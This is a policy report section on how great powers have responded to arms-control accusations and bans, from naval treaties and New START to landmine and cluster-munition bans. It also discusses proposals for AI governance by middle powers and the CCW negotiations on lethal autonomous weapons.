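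Without inspectors, governments argued about compliance with poor information. In the early 1920s the US Navy wanted to raise the elevation of its battleships' guns to fire further. Britain objected that the treaty's limits on rebuilding old ships forbade this. American officials had said that Britain was already doing the same, but had to withdraw the claim when Britain denied it. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar after an explosion, and British staff discovered that the ship was well over the 10,000-ton limit. Britain had no right to demand such a measurement, and nothing came of the discovery.

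Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty because its navy wanted a ratio equal to that of Britain and the United States, and they refused, not because anyone had caught it cheating. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and under the treaty's terms one party's notice ended the agreement for all five.

The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships, but France and Italy did not accept that part. Britain worried that the two countries would outbuild it, so the negotiators added what became known as an escalator clause. If an outsider's construction threatened a party's security, that party could exceed its limits after telling the others, who could then raise theirs in proportion.

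Britain, France and the United States put similar clauses in the treaty they signed in 1936, after Japan had walked out of the talks. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches on condition that Japan agreed by April 1937. Japan did not, and the limit rose to 16 inches. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan, which had begun one of more than 60,000 tons three months earlier, refused to answer. The three governments treated the refusal as sufficient grounds to raise their own ceiling to 45,000 tons in June. These escalator clauses let the parties match an outsider while keeping a limit among themselves, whereas the clause in the Hague gas declaration cancelled the whole promise once an outsider joined a war.

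### Germ weapons

A party to the Biological Weapons Convention can consult a state it suspects or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, most of whom lived or worked downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and received the same answer. It did not take the case to the Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation.

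Better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain and described a weapons programme hidden in nominally civilian laboratories. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership in private, partly to avoid endangering other arms negotiations. Soviet officials denied the programme but let a British and American team visit four institutes in January 1991, where the visitors saw equipment that was hard to justify for civilian research.

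A Soviet team toured American sites that December. Its members included Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, who later wrote that the tour convinced him the United States had no such programme. He emigrated there the following year. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits. These stopped within a few years, after Russia refused to open its military laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

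From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and short-notice investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern about proprietary information. American negotiators also argued that inspectors would probably miss a small weapons programme, because ordinary laboratories and breweries use much of the same equipment, and that visits would expose work on defences against biological weapons.

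These objections match Coe and Vaynman's account of why states refuse inspection, but the United States also had secret projects to hide. In September 2001 American journalists revealed that the government had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could produce germs. Officials said the projects were defensive and therefore lawful. Some arms-control experts thought the projects came close to breaking the convention, and the protocol might have required the United States to declare such work.

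In 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States said that the laboratories worked on public health. It had funded them openly, under a programme that began as an effort to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. Consultations in Geneva that September ended without an agreed conclusion. In October Russia made the first complaint to the Security Council in the convention's history and proposed that the Council's 15 members form a commission to investigate.

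On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten members abstained. It needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without the three votes against. Few governments found Russia's evidence persuasive, and the UN's disarmament chief had told the Council that the UN knew of no such programme and had no mandate to investigate. The lack of inspectors, which had helped the Soviet Union hide a real programme, also meant that no independent body could clear the United States.

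### Missiles that a treaty had abolished

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, according to Nanias's (2026) Slovak blog post *40 ročný odkaz z minulosti* ("A 40-year legacy from the past"). Inspectors watched the destruction and kept visiting former missile sites until their treaty rights ended in 2001.

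In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia asked for proof, and the United States withheld details to protect its intelligence sources. In 2017 the United States identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then said that the missile existed but could fly only 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. In January 2019 it showed the missile's launch canister to journalists and foreign officers, but the canister could not settle how far the missile could fly. The treaty allowed flights beyond the limit from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to American intelligence, Russia used this loophole to fly the 9M729 past 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one.

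Russia made accusations too. It complained about American armed drones and the target missiles used in missile-defence tests, but its strongest complaint concerned a missile-defence base in Romania, whose launchers were closely related to those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from American ships. The United States replied that the Romanian launchers could not fire Tomahawks. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The test supported Russia's point about the technology but did not show that the Romanian base had ever broken the treaty.

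The joint commission met in 2016 and 2017 without result. In December 2018 the United States, with NATO's support, gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. The United States suspended the treaty in February 2019, Russia followed a day later, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August. Like the NPT and the ABM Treaty, the treaty allowed a party to withdraw by citing extraordinary events. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses this type of clause.

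The American accusation that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty was probably true, but American officials also wanted missiles to counter China, which had never joined the treaty. In October 2020, more than a year after the treaty had ended, President Putin offered mutual inspections of the American missile-defence base in Romania and of 9M729 missiles in Kaliningrad. NATO governments dismissed the offer. In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for missiles the treaty had banned to the Philippines, and that November Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. In August 2025 Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by its own moratorium on deploying such weapons.

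### New START

New START gave the United States and Russia until February 2018 to reduce their deployed strategic warheads to 1,550 each. It also limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead, even though it could carry more.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how the United States and Russia checked each other's warheads. Twice a year each government declared its totals and the number of warheads at each missile base. When inspectors arrived at a base, their hosts told them how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. They could check up to ten missiles a year, so a government that lied about its warheads risked exposure. Each country carried out all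 18 of its permitted inspections in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia blocked their return in August 2022 and postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission that November, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. The United States declared Russia in non-compliance in January 2023, and Russia announced the next month that it was suspending the treaty.

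Russia openly refused inspections, so the dispute was over whether it had the right to. According to *Гатилов* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that quotes the diplomat of that name, Moscow cited American breaches and changed circumstances, including Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases with the help of NATO specialists. Russia had also complained for years that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently converted some submarine launch tubes and bombers. But Putin's terms for returning, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, would not have corrected an American breach. He wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms talks.

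The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It retaliated by withholding its own data starting in March 2023 and its notifications starting in June, and it revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It also asked for an emergency meeting of the joint commission, but Russia refused, and the commission could not meet without Russia.

Both governments said they would still respect the numerical limits. The State Department had high confidence that Russia did not greatly exceed them in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. It called this a serious compliance concern, but did not find that Russia's conduct threatened American national security.

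In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The offer did not include inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. American officials wanted a new treaty that covered Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, the American official in charge of arms control, said he knew of no informal agreement, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026).

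### What Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen

The leaders of the three great powers met together for the first time on 19 November 2026, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) devotes two sentences to nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no limits or timetable.

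Trump said that China had offered to stop expanding its arsenal if the United States cut its own by 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi Jinping called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, but did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any arms control. That omission may mean China is more willing to negotiate, though it broke off its last nuclear talks with the United States, held in November 2023, over American arms sales to Taiwan.

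In the same declaration, the three leaders stressed that courts need a state's consent and must respect the immunity of its officials. They also warned the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Putin in 2023, not to abuse its jurisdiction. The three governments agreed more easily about being judged by outsiders than about nuclear weapons.

### A cost no veto can stop

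A veto does not help a great power in bodies that elect their members. The OPCW's Executive Council, which oversees compliance with the chemical weapons ban, has 41 seats. Russia lost its seat in 2023, when it won 65 votes, one fewer than it needed. It has failed in every election since, with 51 votes in 2025 and 46 on 24 November 2026, when Poland won 117 and Estonia 111, according to *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

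Russia's envoy blamed its election defeat on a military bloc that now holds over a third of the seats, and on a voting formula that he said had forced Russia's supporters to vote for its rivals. Ukraine's foreign minister said a state that uses banned chemicals in war cannot oversee the ban. According to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*, the OPCW has confirmed a toxic substance in samples that Ukraine supplied from the front, but Ukraine is still asking the organisation to identify who used it. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

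Losing its Council seat is a real but small penalty for Russia. It can no longer vote when the Council discusses its conduct, and the yearly vote count shows other governments how isolated it is. But Russia remains a party to the convention, and losing the seat has not settled the accusations from the front.

### How accused great powers respond

Accused great powers have denied the charge, accused the accuser, suspended their obligations, withdrawn from the treaty, or built up their forces, in no fixed order. Their choices seem to depend on how much the treaty obliged them to reveal or give up. The Soviet Union could deny having germ weapons for years and stay in the Biological Weapons Convention because the convention had no inspections. Russia tried the same with its 9M729 missile after inspection rights under the INF Treaty had lapsed. New START would have required Russia to admit American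 inspectors to its missile bases during the war in Ukraine, so Russia openly stopped the inspections while promising to respect the treaty's limits. Japan wanted a larger fleet than any agreed ratio would allow, so it gave notice and lawfully left the Washington Naval Treaty.

A state can withdraw from a treaty without accusing another of breaking it. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences, and did not claim that Russia's conduct had forced it out. When an accuser also has its own reason to leave, as the United States did with the INF Treaty, outsiders find it hard to tell whether the accusation is the real reason or a pretext.

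The accuser usually punishes a violation by doing the same thing itself, which works only if it is willing to. The United States could build missiles and withhold data in return. But it had renounced germ weapons in 1969 and did not want to make them again, so it could answer the Soviet programme only with protests and better defences. Withholding data also harms both sides, because each government now knows less about the other's warheads and would take longer to notice cheating.

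The build-up that many experts feared after New START ended has not yet appeared in public estimates. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia has about 4,400 warheads, slightly more than the year before. The large growth in short-range weapons that the Pentagon had predicted five years earlier had not happened. But outsiders cannot see how many warheads each missile carries, and Russia and the United States could field hundreds more within weeks, as Knox (2026) warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*.

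### Are such treaties useless?

Critics argue that treaties like these restrain only the side that obeys them. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, writes that Russia had flouted the treaty for years before it stopped implementing it in 2023, so an extension would have bound the United States alone. The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest example for this view. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after joining, and the United States had given up its own before the convention existed, so the treaty seems to have restrained neither superpower's weapons in those years.

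The other three treaties did limit weapons. At the opening of the Washington conference, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three biggest navies scrap 66 large warships, built or under construction, and the treaty carried out most of his plan. After it took effect, neither Japan nor the United States began another battleship until 1937. The competition moved to cruisers, several of which exceeded the weight limit. Governments obeyed the ban on new battleships, which rivals could check by looking into a shipyard, but cheated on weight, which rivals could not see.

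The INF Treaty eliminated every missile that the two sides had declared. American officials estimated in early 2019 that Russia had deployed about 100 of the disputed 9M729s. This was a serious breach, but the Soviet Union had destroyed about 18 times as many missiles under the treaty. The United States detected the 9M729 without inspectors but could not get Russia to give it up, so the failure was one of enforcement.

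The public data on New START allow a closer test. When the treaty began, the United States had 1,800 deployed warheads and Russia 1,537, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so at first only the United States had to cut. Russia's number then rose until 2016, and some American commentators claimed that it was building up its forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data* showed that a year later, with months left before the deadline, the number had fallen by 235 to 11 above the coming limit. Russia had therefore been 246 warheads above that limit in 2016. The Federation attributed the rise to a temporary overlap as new missiles replaced old ones, so some of the cut might have happened without a treaty. Either way, the exchange of data disproved a claim that could have justified an American build-up.

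Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. The State Department conceded that even full inspections would not have removed all doubt about Russia's warhead total in 2024, but called them "uniquely valuable". Without them, it could rule out a large violation but not a small one. Now that the treaty has expired, even a large increase in Russia's deployed warheads would not break any agreed limit.

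## Can an agreement constrain great powers that stay outside it?

Governments have agreed to ban landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017) without waiting for the great powers. The United States, China and Russia have stayed out of all three treaties, none of which can penalize a country that hasn't joined. If these bans have changed what the great powers do, they did so through reputation, allies or markets.

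### How three bans left the consensus forums

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts unusually cruel or indiscriminate weapons, works by consensus. In May 1996 its members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the mines. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban that nobody had yet negotiated. In 2006 the convention's members failed to agree to open talks on banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. Norway then gathered willing governments in Oslo.

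*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of the Oslo talks to a goal that governments accepted before negotiating, a two-year deadline, voting, and the inclusion of campaign groups. The talks on the other two bans had much the same features.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled consensus forum | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | The same convention | Conference on Disarmament and NPT reviews |
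| Goal fixed in advance | Complete ban on antipersonnel mines | Ban on types that cause unacceptable harm to civilians | A binding prohibition |
| Timetable | 14 months | By the end of 2008 | Two sessions in 2017 |
| If consensus failed | Two-thirds vote | Two-thirds vote | Two-thirds vote |
| Main campaign group | International Campaign to Ban Landmines | Cluster Munition Coalition | International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons |

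Voting weakened a great power's ability to win concessions by threatening to refuse. The United States came to the final landmine talks in September 1997 and asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and looser rules for mines packed with anti-tank weapons. Under a consensus rule, it could have held up the text until it got them. Under the voting rule, it found too little support and withdrew, and 122 states signed in December. The ban was stricter because the United States stayed out, but it did not bind the United States.

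Great powers could still influence the texts through their allies. American allies insisted on a clause in the cluster munitions treaty that lets members fight alongside states that use the weapons. When the UN General Assembly voted on whether to open negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban, the United States and Russia voted against and China abstained, but the proposal passed 113 to 35. No nuclear-armed state attended the talks. In 2018 all five permanent members of the Security Council declared that they would never join the resulting treaty and that it would not bind them.

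### What the outsiders did next

For about 25 years the United States behaved almost as if it had joined the landmine ban. It stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, made none after 1997, and used them only once after the 1991 Gulf War, in Afghanistan. In late 2024 President Joe Biden agreed to send such mines to Ukraine as a "limited exception" to American policy, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. A memo by Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth on 2 December 2025 then removed the geographical limits on American use and let field commanders decide whether to use the mines. In March 2026 American aircraft may have scattered mines in or near populated parts of Iran, according to the Landmine Monitor, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The evidence concerns anti-vehicle mines, which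 the treaty does not ban, and the White House would not comment.

Russia has laid mines widely in Ukraine. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) listed Russia and China among 12 states outside the Mine Ban Treaty that were developing, producing or acquiring mines.

The cluster munitions ban has constrained its members more than outsiders. Human Rights Watch's *cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since governments adopted the text in 2008. Outsiders have used the weapons heavily, including Russia and Ukraine in their war and Iran against Israel. The United States announced at least seven deliveries to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). Campaigners reported that some passed through an American base in Germany, which is a party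 to the ban.

The trade has grown since then. Mines Action Canada reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States, and that Russia has fired North Korean ones in Ukraine. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that the State Department told Congress in August 2026 of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

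The nuclear ban treaty has had the least visible effect. It entered into force in 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has given up a weapon because of it. Still, the United States took it seriously enough to write to governments in 2020 urging them to withdraw their ratifications.

### Why five European states left the landmine ban

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. They were the first countries to withdraw from it. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and at least 47 countries condemned its decision.

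Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the landmine ban treaty in 2012 and plans to start making a million new ones in 2028. Poland wants almost 15 million, and its officials have talked of exporting some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). A neighbour's decision to stay outside a ban can therefore lead members to abandon it.

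Ukraine could not lawfully leave the Mine Ban Treaty, because the treaty does not release a state that is at war. Instead, it "suspended" its obligations, which the treaty does not allow either. The Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine was making and using antipersonnel mines, including some dropped from drones. The treaty still had 162 parties in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined during the previous year.

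### Stigma or lack of need?

Supporters believe the bans make a weapon shameful even for governments that never signed. Wan and colleagues write that the cluster munitions treaty has imposed "real reputational costs" on users, though they do not name a government that suffered them. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, provides better evidence. It stopped making them in 2016, saying that the political climate had made it hard to get export sales approved. Biden's officials also asked Ukraine to promise not to lay the American mines in areas where its own civilians lived, and chose mines whose batteries run down within weeks, precautions they would have had less reason to take if they had expected no criticism.

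Sceptics reply that the United States gave up weapons it did not need. From 1991 to 2022 it mostly fought weaker enemies from the air or with fast-moving troops, and mines would have got in its way. Within 17 months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with artillery shells running short, the United States was sending cluster munitions. Military analysts told reporters that mines could help slow the Russian advance, according to Cyprus Mail's *landmine casualties hit four year high as states exit ban treaty* (2025).

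Need explains the timing better than stigma does. The weapons' effects on civilians did not change between 2012, when Finland joined the landmine treaty, and its withdrawal. But need does not explain everything. Norway also borders Russia and belongs to the same alliance as Finland, yet it has stayed in both treaties. Norway's need is smaller, because its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and Finland's is more than 1,300. But leaving would also have been more embarrassing for Norway, which hosted the final talks on the landmine ban and started the process that led to the cluster munitions ban. Stigma seems to deter governments that have little use for a weapon, but rarely those that are losing ground in a war.

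Many governments could join the landmine ban without the great powers because their own countries benefited directly. A country that stops laying mines spares its own farmers, whatever Russia does. When a technology's dangers cross borders, restraint benefits a country only if enough others join, so every government has a reason to wait for others to join first.

### When a small coalition holds together

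The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties. In a simple example with twenty equal states, each state that restrains itself loses 3.5 and gives all twenty, itself included, a benefit of 1. No state acts alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all twenty act, each gains 20 and loses 3.5, for a net gain of 16.5.

| States that act | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | What a member would get by leaving |
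|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 0, because the rest stop |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0, because the rest stop |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4, because the rest go on |
| 20 | 16.5 | none outside | 19, because the rest go on |

A coalition of four is the smallest whose members gain, and it is stable. If one member left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would lose its own gain of 0.5. The coalition does not grow past four because a fifth member could leave and collect 4 instead of 1.5 while the remaining four carried on. Together the twenty states gain 66 out of a possible 330, and the sixteen outsiders get 64 of that 66.

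Now suppose that two great powers hold 40 per cent of the dangerous capacity each, while the other eighteen states share the remaining 20 per cent. The total costs and benefits of restraint stay the same, but each state's restraint contributes to them in proportion to its capacity. Restraint by one great power then gives every state 8 and costs that power 28. Restraint by one of the smaller states gives every state about 0.22 and costs that state about 0.78. A coalition of four smaller states is still stable, but it gives every state only about 0.9 of the 20 available. Even if all eighteen joined, they could provide only a fifth of the available benefit.

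A great power would lose 20 by joining, because it gives up 28 and gets back only 8 from its own restraint. Others would have to offer or threaten something worth more than 20 to change its mind. The eighteen smaller states could afford to pay, since each would gain 16 if both great powers held back, and paying each power 20 would cost each of them only 2.2. The difficulty is getting eighteen governments to share the bill. In AI, the split between the great powers and the rest is even more lopsided, since the United States and China host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*.

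### Denying outsiders trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how members can put economic pressure on outsiders to join. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties, and later stop exporting to them, unless the non-party proved that it followed the rules anyway. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Every UN member has since joined, and parties hardly ever had to use the trade ban.

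The same example of twenty equal states shows why the minimum number of ratifications matters. Suppose each state gains 0.3 from trade with each of the others, and coalition members stop trading with outsiders. In a coalition of four, each member loses trade with sixteen states and nets −4.3. But once fourteen states have joined, the next one gets 10.0 by joining and 9.8 by staying out, so it joins, and so do the rest. If the treaty takes effect only when fifteen states ratify, no government risks being stuck in a small coalition that leaves its members worse off. Once all twenty are in, a state's payoff would fall from 16.5 to 13.3 if it left.

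Great powers are harder to influence by withholding trade. In the lopsided version, eighteen states would each have to withhold trade worth about 1.1 to a great power, nearly four times what was enough among equals. If only ten did so, each would have to withhold 2. The great power could also retaliate.

The United States helped write the ozone treaty, the Soviet Union joined early, and China joined in 1991 after richer parties had agreed to pay poorer countries' extra costs. So although the treaty's record is good evidence that trade measures can stop smaller states from free-riding, it is weak evidence that they can bring in a reluctant great power.

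### Three proposals for AI

Three proposals from 2026 would start AI agreements without waiting for Washington or Beijing. They use different kinds of pressure.

Wan and colleagues want willing states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons as Norway did on cluster munitions. This would happen outside the consensus talks in Geneva, which were due to report in November 2026. They accept that the largest military powers would not be bound at first, but expect the standard to spread. The record on cluster munitions gives them some support, since a ban can hold among its members for years. But the great powers returned to the weapon when they wanted it, and autonomous weapons would probably be useful to them from the start. Shaming a state also requires proof of what it used. An unexploded bomblet is evidence of a cluster munition, but the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person or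 software chose the target.

In an October commentary, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members, often called middle powers, admit AI products only from companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. These countries would also share testing facilities and incident reports, and agree on limits for frontier AI before a summit in Geneva in June 2027. The proposal applies the Montreal idea to companies, which may comply even if their governments would not.

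Robert Trager, an Oxford political scientist, adds restrictions on supply. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager (2026) proposed a standard-setting body that governments could create by a summit declaration within months. It would certify countries whose laws met agreed safety standards, without sending inspectors into companies, and ask members to trade in AI only with certified countries. It could also collect data from firms that rent out computing power. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea could withhold memory, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials. Trager thinks Beijing and Washington would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

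His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It began with a paragraph in a 1989 summit declaration by the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies. It now has 40 members, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards. Countries that fall short go on a grey list or a black list, and banks avoid them. In June 2026 the Task Force put Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina on the grey list and kept Iran on the black list, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

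The Task Force has had much less effect on great powers. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States their lowest grade for rules on disclosing who owns companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from its main requirement. The Task Force never listed the United States. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not listed Russia by the end of 2025, despite Ukraine's requests. The Task Force decides by consensus, so members friendly to a country can block its listing. By Trager's own account, banks obey partly because they fear losing access to dollars, which the United States controls, so a body that began without the United States would lack that threat.

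In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that no American government would let others dictate how its companies develop AI, and that a developer who found European rules too burdensome would call on Washington to retaliate. He also argues that any member that broke ranks would be rewarded. He grants that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". The Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) adds that middle powers differ too much in interests and values to keep a united front, and that both superpowers may try to thwart them.

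Threats from middle powers have sometimes worked. The Hindustan Times article *How to survive a predatory world order* reports that when President Trump threatened to take Greenland from Denmark in 2026, European governments prepared trade measures, markets fell, and he settled for a security pact. But the article describes more cases of weakness than of defiance, and Europe was defending territory, which unites governments more easily than a testing standard would.

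To keep members from ignoring the import and export restrictions, an earlier version of Trager's plan (Trager, Harack and Reuel, 2023) would certify only countries that apply those restrictions themselves. A government that kept selling chip-making equipment to uncertified countries would then lose its own access to the club.

The proposals also depend on buyers being able to do without the product. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US government's intervention took two leading American models offline worldwide for 18 days. Washington can therefore deny access to the same models that middle powers would threaten to refuse. Either kind of interruption would hurt a country that has built its hospitals or cyber defences around an American model.

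Chatham House doubts that either great power would join. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, and China cannot accept outsiders examining model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The body Trager proposes avoids China's objection because it would review laws instead of inspecting laboratories. It could therefore certify a country with good laws and poor enforcement. If Beijing applied a strict law loosely, members would have only company data to detect it.

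Governments have begun to form a group. In September 2026, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for controls on frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Barrett's logic suggests that they should agree in advance how many states, and which ones, must join before any trade restriction begins. The Netherlands would hesitate to withhold its machines if it had to face American or Chinese retaliation alone, but it would have less to fear if the rule took effect only once Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had made the same promise.

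## How have great powers acted in the talks on autonomous weapons?

The talks on autonomous weapons have stayed within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whereas the governments that banned landmines and cluster munitions had to negotiate outside it. The convention's 128 parties include the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel, so a deal there would cover nearly every state that makes autonomous weapons. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of those governments can block or weaken what the others propose.

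### Mandates since 2013

The parties agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons, and the meetings began in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties have since renewed the talks every few years with a slightly stronger mandate.

| Year | What the parties asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology |
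| 2016 | Explore options and agree on possible recommendations |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument within two years, with its legal force left open |

Shortly before the 2021 review conference, a US official, Josh Dorosin, told the experts that the best way forward was "a non-binding code of conduct", SpaceWar reported. Russia did not want to commit itself in advance. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a German report on the failed attempt to outlaw the weapons, the conference sent the subject back to the experts, although many governments had hoped for more. The Swiss delegation, speaking also for Germany, complained that some countries had abused the consensus rule.

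Russia has also used the rules of procedure to try to restrict observers. In November 2023 it objected to their presence, so the parties held their annual meeting in informal mode and negotiated the outcome behind closed doors. *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, called this unprecedented. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) described how it happened again a year later, when Russia would confirm the rules only if the meeting restricted what observers could do. In 2025 the parties cut the annual meeting to 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

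Russia complains that observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, use the meetings to make political accusations against it. The complaint is probably sincere, because observers have had much to accuse Russia of since it invaded Ukraine, but it also delays the talks on autonomous weapons. Russia has said it does not want the talks to produce new rules.

### What disappeared from the draft

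From 2024 the experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. They met formally for 30 days over three years to work on it. The December 2025 version (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a person had set the target's parameters beforehand. Otherwise, almost every government could have said that a human had chosen the targets by programming the machine.

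The hardest argument was over how much human involvement to require. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Britain, Germany, Brazil and others supported the phrase in 2025, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia called it subjective. The United States said it was a new term and not a requirement of international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought.

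The experts adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Two days later the parties met to prepare for the review conference, and several listed what the final bargaining had removed. The table draws on the machine transcript of their speeches in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| Subject | Change in the final text | Who pointed it out |
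|---|---|---|
| Reliability, predictability and traceability | References gone, after appearing in every earlier version | Brazil, Cuba |
| Prohibitions | Less clear wording | Brazil |
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit | No recognition that existing law forbids them | Brazil |
| Ethical considerations | Gone | Cuba, Panama |
| Guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice | Missing | Panama |
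| Legal review of weapons after modification | Left for later talks | France, United States |

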